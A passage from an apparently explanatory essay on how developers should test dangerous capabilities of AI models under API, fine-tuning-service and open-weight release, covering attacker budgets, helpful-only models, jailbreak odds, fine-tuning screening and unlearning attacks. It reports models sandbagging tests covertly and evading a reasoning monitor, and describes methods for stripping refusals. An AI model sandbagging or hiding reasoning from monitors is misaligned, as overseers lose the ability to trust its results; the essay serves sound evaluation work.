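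Teaching new skills is likely to cost more. In training with rewards, the model generates many attempts and learns from them. At Beam's price of $5.49 per million generated tokens for Kimi K2.6, generating a billion tokens and training on them would cost about $10,300. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, between $1 million and $10 million.

Some attacks may not need a large model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing power needed for a range of attack campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten old V100 chips, which cost thousands of dollars in total on eBay, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns.

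Testers should estimate the cost of altering the weights separately from the cost of running the altered model. Hardware prices may keep a small group from running a very large altered model privately for months, but testers should assume that even an attacker with under $1,000 can obtain a model that rarely refuses.

### Assuming too little and assuming too much

If a test assumes too weak an attacker, it makes the model look safer than it is. Zhang notes, for example, that hacking tests with small token budgets have probably understated what attackers could do. This mistake matters most for published weights, because the developer can't add safeguards afterwards.

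Assuming the strongest attacker imaginable is also a mistake, because an attacker with all of the developer's resources could train a comparable model without waiting for the release. The test would show that such an attacker is dangerous but reveal little about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow.

To see which attacker tells a developer most, let R(*B*) be the best score that an attacker with budget *B* could reach without the new model. Publishing the weights then adds E(weights, *B*) − R(*B*). The invented model might give these results:

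| Attacker | Score with the new weights | Score without them | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who can only write prompts | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Team that can fine-tune | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Rival developer | 80 | 78 | 2 |

The release helps the team most. Testers who looked only at the individual would report a score well below the threshold of 60, while those who looked only at the rival developer would report one far above it, even though the release had contributed almost nothing to that score. If the team shared its altered model, the individual could also reach 63, and the amount the release adds to that person's score would rise from 5 to 28.

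The argument that powerful attackers "could do it anyway" works only for those who would have had a comparable model at about the same time without the release. Zhang's top money tier starts at $10 million and has no upper limit, so it includes both a group with $20 million and a state with billions. The group could afford a great deal of fine-tuning but probably not the training of a frontier model, and published weights would let it skip that training. Even a state that could train its own model might need another year to do so, in which case the release would give it a model a year sooner.

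A sensible default is therefore to assume the strongest attacker who could not soon build such a model themselves. For published weights, this is close to the well-resourced actor Tse and colleagues have in mind. Developers also need to consider a weaker attacker if they want to know how many people a release would help, since there are far more individuals than well-resourced teams.

### What developers say about their assumed attackers

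Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies, as of 21 April 2026, and most were brief. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to a person without subject expertise, and Anthropic's to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic adds expert-backed teams with moderate resources for novel weapons, but describes no attacker for cyberattacks. Microsoft distinguishes people with a scientific education from those with a PhD in a related field. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either these weapons or cyberattacks.

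The small AI company Magic gives one of the most concrete descriptions. In its policy, it considers whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can design a test around those details, but "well-resourced", a term used in several policies, could describe almost anyone from a criminal gang to a government.

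Vague descriptions of attackers matter more because companies promise realistic tests in the same policies. OpenAI aims to match the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve, and Meta says it considers attackers' money, computing power and access to laboratories. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing whom it is meant to imitate. The policies seldom specify even basic details, such as whether the attacker gets 5 attempts at a task or 100.

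Google DeepMind goes further than most in its policy by connecting attackers' resources to their access. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources, and so probably couldn't steal its models. It compares them with the third of five attacker levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The argument is reasonable about who would carry out the theft but less convincing about who would end up with the weights, because a syndicate could sell or leak them to people who couldn't have stolen them.

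The biggest gap is among developers that publish their weights, who have the least control after release. Zhang found that major ones, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not publicly described the attackers they assume. Their testing has a similar gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none.

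## Testing a model that outsiders can only query

An attacker who can reach a model only through an API can get more out of it by writing better prompts, building better software around it and making more attempts. Testers should do all three as far as the assumed attacker's budget allows. They also have to deal with refusals and filters, which can hide what the model can do.

### Settings, scaffolds and attempts

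Developers often sell one model at several settings, with the higher ones using more computation on each answer. Testers should use the strongest setting that customers can buy. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticizes OpenAI for publishing a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, which it describes as probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of task. Parv, one of the outside researchers who wrote it, had noticed the difference in capability between such settings by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and getting a markedly better result.

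The researchers later added that the Pro versions are probably the Thinking models with extra computation and scaffolding. This may explain why OpenAI let one set of tests cover both, but the problem remains, because extra computation and scaffolding are two of the main ways to raise a model's performance. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately only where it could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. A developer can't be sure where that is without running some tests at both settings, so it could run a few at each and repeat the full set if the results differ widely.

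Testers also need the tools that customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with such tools. OpenAI ran Astra in its coding agent, Codex, at the highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The attack on the kernel took less than 12 hours.

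The experts who supervised these runs could not offer ideas or steer the research. That rule suits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human help. But OpenAI notes that a human researcher usually works alongside the agent, pointing it at promising targets and away from dead ends, and an attacker could do the same. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, capability tests measure what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. To measure what an actor could accomplish, testers should let a person with the assumed attacker's skills direct the model.

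When testers make repeated attempts, they should report both the average success rate and the share of tasks the model solved at least once. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long simulated attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved six. The attacker's budget should determine how many attempts testers allow, and failed attempts count towards that budget. In a test of reverse engineering, for example, OpenAI gave each model four attempts, kept the best result and added up the tokens from all four. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges this way and Sol 68.7%.

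### A helpful-only model in place of a search for jailbreaks

A tester could try to get past refusals as an attacker would, by looking for a jailbreak. But such a search has no clear end. If testers find no jailbreak in two weeks, someone else may find one in the third. Testers therefore learn little from a failed search about what the model could do for someone who succeeded.

Testers can avoid searching for a jailbreak by using a helpful-only model, which almost never refuses. They run it with the filters off and with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts they would use for the released model. The result approximates what an attacker would get from a jailbreak that worked every time. API customers don't have access to a helpful-only model, but some may find a jailbreak, so the test still represents something they might achieve.

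Making a helpful-only model can take extra work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. The developer then has no earlier version without refusals and has to create one for the test.

Before relying on the results, testers should send the helpful-only model dangerous requests to check that it complies. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests, and that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused. Testers should also compare the helpful-only model with the released one on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only model does worse, the extra training has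 probably damaged it, and its scores on the dangerous tasks will be too low.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to a helpful-only model. OpenAI gave one version of Astra to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production filters off.

### Estimating ability from a model that still refuses

When testers have only the ordinary model, they can adjust its score for refusals. For four tests of laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reported both Astra's ordinary score and its score with every refusal counted as correct. The thresholds in this table are OpenAI's estimates of expert performance.

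| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the outcome only on the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Without the adjustment, Astra would have appeared well below the expert level on that test. On the test of published protocols, Astra stays below the threshold even if every refusal is counted as a correct answer, so refusals can't explain that result.

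SecureBio instead adjusts scores by leaving out the questions a model refuses. The 60-question tacit-knowledge test shows how much this choice can matter. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%. This method assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the others, whereas OpenAI's assumes it would have answered all of them correctly. OpenAI's method is safer for ruling out a danger, but it can exaggerate the ability of a model that refuses often. If the ordinary and adjusted scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the developer should repeat the test with a helpful-only model.

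### How a helpful-only score can mislead

A helpful-only score may overstate what users can get from the released model, because a jailbreak may produce one useful answer and then a refusal. This is a particular problem for the attacker in long tasks. If a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working at each step of a 20-step task, the chance of getting through every step without a refusal is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The attacker can retry, but each retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single bad answer and uses refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down.

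A helpful-only score may also be too low. The training that removes refusals can damage other abilities, and Redwood Research notes that some reluctance to do dangerous tasks may survive it. Astra's results on three tests related to designing biological agents were mixed:

- **Predicting how mutations change a protein:** the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60.
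- **Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells:** the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.
- **Predicting how a virus and its host evolve:** the ordinary model scored 13.13 and the helpful-only model 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. Lower scores are better on this test.

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one. These differences may be mostly noise, and neither model reached any of the thresholds. Still, testers can't assume that the model without refusals will score higher. On the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores, which seems right for any test where both models give real answers.

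### Reporting results with and without safeguards

A helpful-only result doesn't show how hard it is for users to reach the dangerous ability. For that, testers have to attack the model as the developer releases it. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish both results, and describe what each combination would mean for a release:

| | The released model refuses reliably | The released model often complies |
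|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | An API release may be safe with restrictions. The developer should not publish the weights. | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release. |
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | An API release or published weights are probably both safe. | Release may still be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives. |

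In a demonstration with models current in early 2025, Bowen and colleagues used multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 open-ended questions that sounded more dangerous to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on ability. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally suitable for an API release. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about either model, but the results show why developers need to measure both ability and compliance.

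One objection to testing refusals is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. If the model can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards, it doesn't matter how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals now prepares the developer for later models that are dangerous. That is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't make the present release depend on the result.

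The objection is weaker for the leading models of 2026, because many of them have already crossed at least one threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's newer tests therefore measure whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. For the lower threshold, the result of testing without safeguards is no longer in doubt, so the case for an API release depends on the safeguards.

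For at least some tests, developers now publish results for both the helpful-only version of a model and the fully trained one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports on whether the model can run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained model refused. Together, these results mean that a jailbreak alone would not make the campaign work.

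However, "with safeguards" can mean several things. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters it uses in production, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. A user would also face the filters and the risk of a ban. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on that test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Such figures are useful for deciding whether to release a model through an API only if the reader knows which safeguards were switched on.

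Testers should also measure safeguards over many attempts. In some of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker talks to Astra over several turns and adjusts its approach, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt also carries a 5% chance that the developer bans the account, the chance of success before a ban is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17%. For an attacker who can open ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%. The tester therefore needs to know how often attacks get through, how quickly the developer detects them and how easily a banned user can return.

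Even when a model's refusals and filters work well, attackers can use its outputs to improve an open model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), this method recovered about 40% of a capability gap.

### When the model itself may be holding back

The procedure so far assumes that the model tries its best once nothing makes it refuse. The main objection to testing an API model only with methods its users could carry out is that the model may instead be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse in a test than it could.

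Redwood Research distinguishes human-bounding from generalization-bounding elicitation. In both, testers replace something they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. In human-bounding elicitation, the testers stand in for human attackers, and one can judge whether they are good enough by comparing their skill and labour with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are more skilled. The contractors may not outdo the whole community of people who work on open models, but they can read the same published research as the terrorists.

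Generalization-bounding elicitation uses another version of the model as the stand-in. This is harder to judge because testers must consider why the model might do worse in the test than in real use. Besides sandbagging, the model may have some remaining aversion to harm, or may imitate how a human would do a task when it has a better method of its own.

Helpful-only training can remove a bad habit if the habit also shows up during that training. An aversion to harm probably shows up if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. But a model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and helpful-only training would then leave the sandbagging in place. Redwood proposes fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, so that training penalizes holding back. This makes sense even for an API model, because the model could use a hidden ability in deployment without anyone fine-tuning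 it first.

Researchers have tested fine-tuning on models that hide an ability behind a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* starts from the premise that simple prompting often fails to reveal everything a model can do, and that fine-tuning is more robust. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples or writing the start of its answer worked reasonably well, while activation steering, which edits the model's internal activations, was ineffective. The two prompting methods don't require access to the model's internals, so deeper access doesn't guarantee a better test. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently to fine-tuning than a password-locked one.

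Fine-tuning can fail too. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, with five chosen at random for training and the other five kept for the final test. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task lands in the final test, the training may not correct the sandbagging. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model to work at a human level when it could do better. Training with rewards doesn't have this problem, but the model can avoid trying its best strategy and so never be rewarded for it. Testers can reduce that risk by telling the model which strategies to try and checking that it does so competently.

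Fine-tuning may also lead testers to overestimate what a model could already do, because it may teach the model a new ability. A large gain after a handful of examples suggests that the model already had the ability, since learning a difficult skill usually takes much more data than learning to stop withholding one. A gradual gain over thousands of examples is more ambiguous.

### How seriously to take sandbagging

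Redwood Research's essay expressed doubt that the models available at the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. If developers could show that a model was incapable of it, prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. Newer evidence makes that harder to show. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. In some runs, OpenAI also told it to avoid detection by a monitor that read its written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra missed on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

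Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show that it can sandbag covertly but not that it tends to. Still, a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that the model isn't capable enough. The developer has to either argue that the model isn't inclined to sandbag or test for it by fine-tuning the model.

Results that break a pattern are one warning sign. Redwood suggests checking whether a new model falls below the trend set by earlier ones, or fails easy problems while solving harder ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging partly because of such a result. In OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in biology, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi's best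 guess is that it did so here and tried less hard.

The conflicting results could have a more ordinary explanation than sandbagging, since the tests measure different things, small declines are common, and a model may improve at one kind of biology without improving at another. SecureBio's results were also mixed, and two experts judged the model weak at coming up with threats. This evidence is too weak to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra was sandbagging, but it seems strong enough to justify fine-tuning the model on a few of the biology tasks where the results conflict. That would take much less work than fine-tuning it for every dangerous task.

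### What a score from an unrealistic method means

Testers may have three reasons to use a method that attackers lack, and the same score means something different in each case. In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 60, and the model scored 40 with the best prompting and scaffold and 63 with unrestricted fine-tuning.

Suppose the testers fine-tuned the model to get a conservative bound on what API users could do. A score comfortably below 60 would have been reassuring about API users too. But a score of 63 doesn't show that they can cross the threshold, so the testers still have to work out what users could achieve with prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

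Testers may instead want a quick stand-in for realistic attacks that are slow to find. A helpful-only model can stand in for successful jailbreaks, and some evidence suggests that tampering tests can predict how well attacks on the input will work. A high score on a stand-in is a reason for concern, and a low score is somewhat reassuring. Both deserve more weight the more closely the stand-in has matched real attacks on similar models. Testers should check the match by trying at least some real jailbreaks on the released model and comparing the results.

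Testers who want to detect a hidden ability should look mainly at how the model got from 40 to 63. If most of the gain came after fine-tuning on only a few examples, they should suspect that the model already had the ability, stop relying on the score of 40, and find out whether the model might use the ability in deployment or whether a better prompt could bring it out. They still couldn't say that users can reach 63. If fine-tuning hadn't raised the score, that would be some evidence against sandbagging, but only on tasks similar to those used in training.

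Testers should record the purpose of a test before they run it. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the score can call it unrealistic, even if the test was meant to find a hidden ability. Critics can make the opposite mistake and present the same score as proof that any customer could use the model to do the dangerous task.

If the developer wrongly concludes that API users can reach 63, it may needlessly delay the model, limit it to vetted organisations or add filters that block legitimate work in medicine and security. If only someone with the weights could get the model to 63, stricter filters for customers would not reduce that danger, and the money would be better spent on protecting the weights. Repeated false alarms could also lead the people who decide on releases to take the next warning less seriously.

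Helpful-only testing requires a model without refusals, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that creating one adds a security risk, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. They recommend strict security and access limits for such models. The risk seems worth taking for a model that might be near a threshold, since the developer would otherwise have to guess how dangerous the model would be without its refusals.

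## Testing a model with a fine-tuning service

A customer of a fine-tuning service can do everything an API user can, and can also have the provider train the model on data the customer supplies. Testers need to measure what that training adds. They also need to know how much the result depends on the provider's checks, because those checks can fail.

### From an uploaded file to a hosted model

In the simplest kind of service, the customer writes a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a training job. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer an ID for the fine-tuned model, which the customer can query like any other.

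Google's service works similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can adjust the number of passes through the data, the size of each training step and the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights that Google trains).

Some services also offer training with rewards, for which the customer supplies prompts and a way to score the model's answers. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, including programs they wrote themselves, and says a typical dataset has dozens to a few hundred prompts. Customers can also train a model on examples first and then with rewards.

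Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, points out that customers update the model without direct access to its parameters. They also can't read or edit its activations, can't use the trained model unobserved, and have to choose from the training methods the service offers.

### What the provider controls

The provider can intervene at four points:

1. Before training, it can screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If Microsoft finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Customers cannot change the thresholds.
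2. During training, it can limit the method and the amount. For Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud caps the training file at 1 gigabyte and 10 million text examples. Microsoft pauses reward training once a job has cost $5,000.
3. After training, it can test the model before the customer gets to use it. OpenAI checks the model's behaviour in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any of them. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model, and Microsoft also requires a safety evaluation for the partly trained model that a customer gets by pausing a job.
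4. Once the model is in use, it can monitor requests and cut people off. OpenAI can delay an answer while it runs more checks, or block an individual user. A company that resells access to Gemini can now label each request with an anonymous user ID, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so that Google can act against one person instead of the company's whole project.

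The limits on training data and cost are unlikely to stop an attacker. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so few people will reach a cap of 10 million. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit.

The published checks on data and trained models also look mainly for harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's categories include advice on illegal acts, which could catch some requests about weapons, but neither company lists a category for skill in biology or hacking. Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence of whether a trained model has crossed a capability threshold.

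Providers may run further checks that they don't describe. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had blocked a training file even though OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of its examples. The customer may have made a mistake, and this is only one complaint, but it suggests that OpenAI screens training data more strictly than the public tool does. If so, some legitimate customers will have harmless files rejected.

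Research has found that hosted fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which people got past providers' screening, so testers should treat screening as a safeguard that sometimes fails.

### The realistic intervention set

Let *T* be the set of training runs that the service offers and that pass the provider's checks, including the option of not training at all. After a run *t*, the customer can use any API method *j*, such as a better prompt, a scaffold or repeated attempts. With *s*(*t*, *j*) as the resulting score and *c* as cost, the elicited capability is:

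E(service, *B*) = max { *s*(*t*, *j*) : *t* ∈ *T*, *j* ∈ *I*(API), *c*(*t*) + *c*(*j*, *t*) ≤ *B* }

Because *T* includes the option of not training, the result can't be lower than for the same model behind an ordinary API. Activation editing and weight surgery (changing chosen weights directly, as abliteration does) fall outside the set because they require access that the customer doesn't have.

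Training on examples can make a model worse at hard problems, because the examples contain answers without the reasoning behind them. For Gemini 2.5 models trained this way, Google Cloud suggests turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting. For a task that needs long reasoning, testers should also try reward training and run the trained model at several reasoning settings. Providers also save versions of the model from different points in training, and testers should score each one and keep the best.

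Training uses up part of the attacker's budget. From Gemini 3 onwards, a trained model also costs 1.5 times as much to query as the base model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and each attempt at a task costs $30 with the base model, which allows 33 attempts. If the attacker spends $100 on training, each attempt costs $45 and the remaining $900 pays for 20. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the untrained model succeeds at least once 49% of the time. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 5% increases this to 64%, but training that raises it only to 3% reduces it to 46%, so the attacker would have done better to spend everything on attempts.

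According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, reward training also can't improve a model that never succeeds at the task, since there are no good answers to reinforce. But a test with only a few attempts can miss rare successes, so a model that fails every attempt may still be improvable this way. Even if the true success rate is zero, a customer could first train the model on examples until it succeeds occasionally and then switch to rewards.

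### Training with the screening on, then off

The first part of the test measures what customers can get from the service as sold. Testers open an ordinary account and prepare training data using only the skills and money the assumed attacker would have. If the provider rejects a file, they can revise and resubmit it until the point where the provider would close a customer's account. They then give the trained model the dangerous task, using the best prompts and scaffold and the most attempts that the remaining budget allows.

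Tse and colleagues note that harmless data can weaken refusals too, so testers should also train a copy on ordinary business data and measure how often it refuses harmful requests. A company that trains a customer-service model might weaken its refusals without noticing and then offer it to thousands of people, some of whom may want to misuse it.

For the second part, the provider switches off the data screening and the checks on the trained model, and testers use the most effective training data they can produce. Everything else stays the same, including the training methods and adapter sizes. These limits can stay because training runs on the provider's own machines, where a customer can't select a method the service doesn't offer. Screening, by contrast, depends on a judgement about each file, which can be wrong. If testers dropped the other limits too, they would be doing unrestricted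 fine-tuning, which is the right test for published weights.

The filters on the model's inputs and outputs need the same setting in both parts. Otherwise, the difference between the scores would reflect the effect of the filters as well as the screening. Ideally, testers would run each trained model twice, once with the filters on and once with them off.

With the filters off, the invented model from earlier, with its threshold of 60, might give these results:

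| What the attacker can do | Score |
|---|---|
| Use the API without training | 40 |
| Train through the service, with screening | 50 |
| Train through the service, without screening | 61 |
| Fine-tune the weights without restriction | 63 |

The provider's screening is all that keeps the model's score from rising from 50 to 61, past the threshold, so the provider has to show separately that it can rely on the screening. A score of 50 in the first part isn't enough, because it shows only that one team failed to get more past the screening in the time it had. Better evidence would include how often the screening catches harmful files when skilled people try to get past it, and how quickly the provider finds and deletes a trained model that should have failed.

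If the unscreened score had been 52, the provider could have tolerated a screen that let a fair amount through, at least for this task. It makes sense to run the unscreened test first, because a score well below the threshold would make a detailed study of the screening unnecessary. The unscreened score is an upper bound only if the testers train the model at least as well as an attacker would, so a score just below the threshold should not reassure anybody.

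A failure in screening can do more damage than a single successful jailbreak. A jailbreak may stop working partway through a long task, but a model that has lost its refusals in training may comply at every step, for as long as the provider hosts it. The filters and monitoring are still obstacles to misuse, so testers also need the scores with the filters on. Strong screening is still clearly needed, and Bowen and colleagues argue that when refusals are preventing the use of a dangerous ability, companies should develop highly reliable safeguards before they offer fine-tuning.

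Outside evaluators can run the first part as ordinary customers, but they need the provider's help with the second. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers will learn things that would help attackers if leaked. They suggest giving such access through an API that hides the parameters, with accounts that expire automatically and a log of what each evaluator does. A fine-tuning service already meets most of these conditions. The provider could give evaluators a temporary account with the screening off, and delete the trained models afterwards.

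### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

The leading providers mostly offer fine-tuning for their smaller or older models. OpenAI is closing its service. It closed it to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model. It will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. It lists only versions of GPT-4.1 for training on examples. Customers can keep using a trained model until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January.

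Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which also sells them, after OpenAI's own fine-tuning service ends. In May 2026, Microsoft announced invitation-only reward training for GPT-5. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December. A developer that assessed only its own service would miss fine-tuning access offered by other companies.

Under its terms, Anthropic may offer fine-tuning. In November 2024, Amazon began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). AWS lists the model for fine-tuning alongside Amazon's own Nova models.

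Google's fine-tuning service offers the most recent models. Its release notes list training on examples as generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models from 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20 November. The notes up to 23 November list no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model.

The two-part test probably matters most for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This model is the default in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws. Google also makes a version with extra cybersecurity training, which it restricts to approved customers. It would be useful to know how close a customer could get to the restricted version by fine-tuning the ordinary one, with and without the screening.

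There is little public evidence on whether companies test for this, and it is getting old. Bowen and colleagues' survey of company reports, published in early 2025, found that Google had reported no dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 without its safeguards, even though customers could fine-tune it. That doesn't show what Google or anyone else tests now. To judge a current system card, readers need to know whether the testers evaluated a fine-tuned version of the model and whether the screening was on. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that outside reviewers can interpret a company's results more accurately if they know whether it tested fine-tuned variants.

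The date of the tests also matters. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, 11 weeks before it opened general fine-tuning. Tests done for the September release could cover the fine-tuning service only if Google had fine-tuned the model in advance. If it had not, it should have reopened the assessment when it enabled fine-tuning.

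## Testing a model whose weights will be published

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can change the model in ways that no provider offers, and nobody screens their training data or closes their account. Only their budget and the current state of knowledge limit the changes they can realistically make. Testers therefore have to modify the model at least as well as the assumed attacker would, and then measure what it can do.

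### What possession of the weights allows

Unrestricted fine-tuning matters most. Let θ stand for all of the model's weights, and let the loss *L*(θ) be a number that is high when the model predicts a set of training examples badly. The gradient ∇*L*(θ) is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

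θ_new = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

The step size η is called the learning rate. Fine-tuning repeats this calculation, usually with a new batch of examples each time. A fine-tuning service does the same calculation, but a person with the weights also chooses the loss, the learning rate, which weights to change and how long to train.

Activation editing leaves θ alone. While a model processes text, each of its layers passes a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, to the next. The editor adds another list *v*, multiplied by a strength α:

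*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

If *v* corresponds to a concept or habit, a positive α strengthens it and a negative α weakens it. Setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

Other, cruder changes include pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero; merging, which combines the weights of several models; and further pretraining, which resumes the first and longest stage of training, using large amounts of new text. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging and quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. People often prune or quantize a model just to save money, so testers should include these changes even if they expect few skilled attackers.

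Users can also switch off any filter that comes with the weights and make as many attempts as they can afford. In the earlier example, an API user had a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the risk of a ban limited their overall chance to about 17%. With downloaded weights there is no account to ban, so the same person could make 300 attempts and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Eleven attacks on models that had "unlearned" biology

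Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models, including the one whose results appeared earlier alongside those for the original Llama 3 8B. They made 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saving eight versions from each method's training run. Other researchers had published the remaining one.

GradDiff makes the model worse at predicting the hazardous text. RMU, RepNoise and Representation Rerouting (RR) disrupt the activations that such text produces, and RMU + LAT adds training against attacks on the activations. ELM trains the model to behave as if it didn't know the subject, PB&J removes selected patterns from the activations, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

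Five of the eleven attacks changed only the input:

- Two used gradients to search for words that would bring out the knowledge.
- One searched for words that the model itself found likely.
- One had another language model write and revise the added text.
- One was a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.

The other six tampered with the model:

- Two altered activations, one where the words enter the model and one at a later layer.
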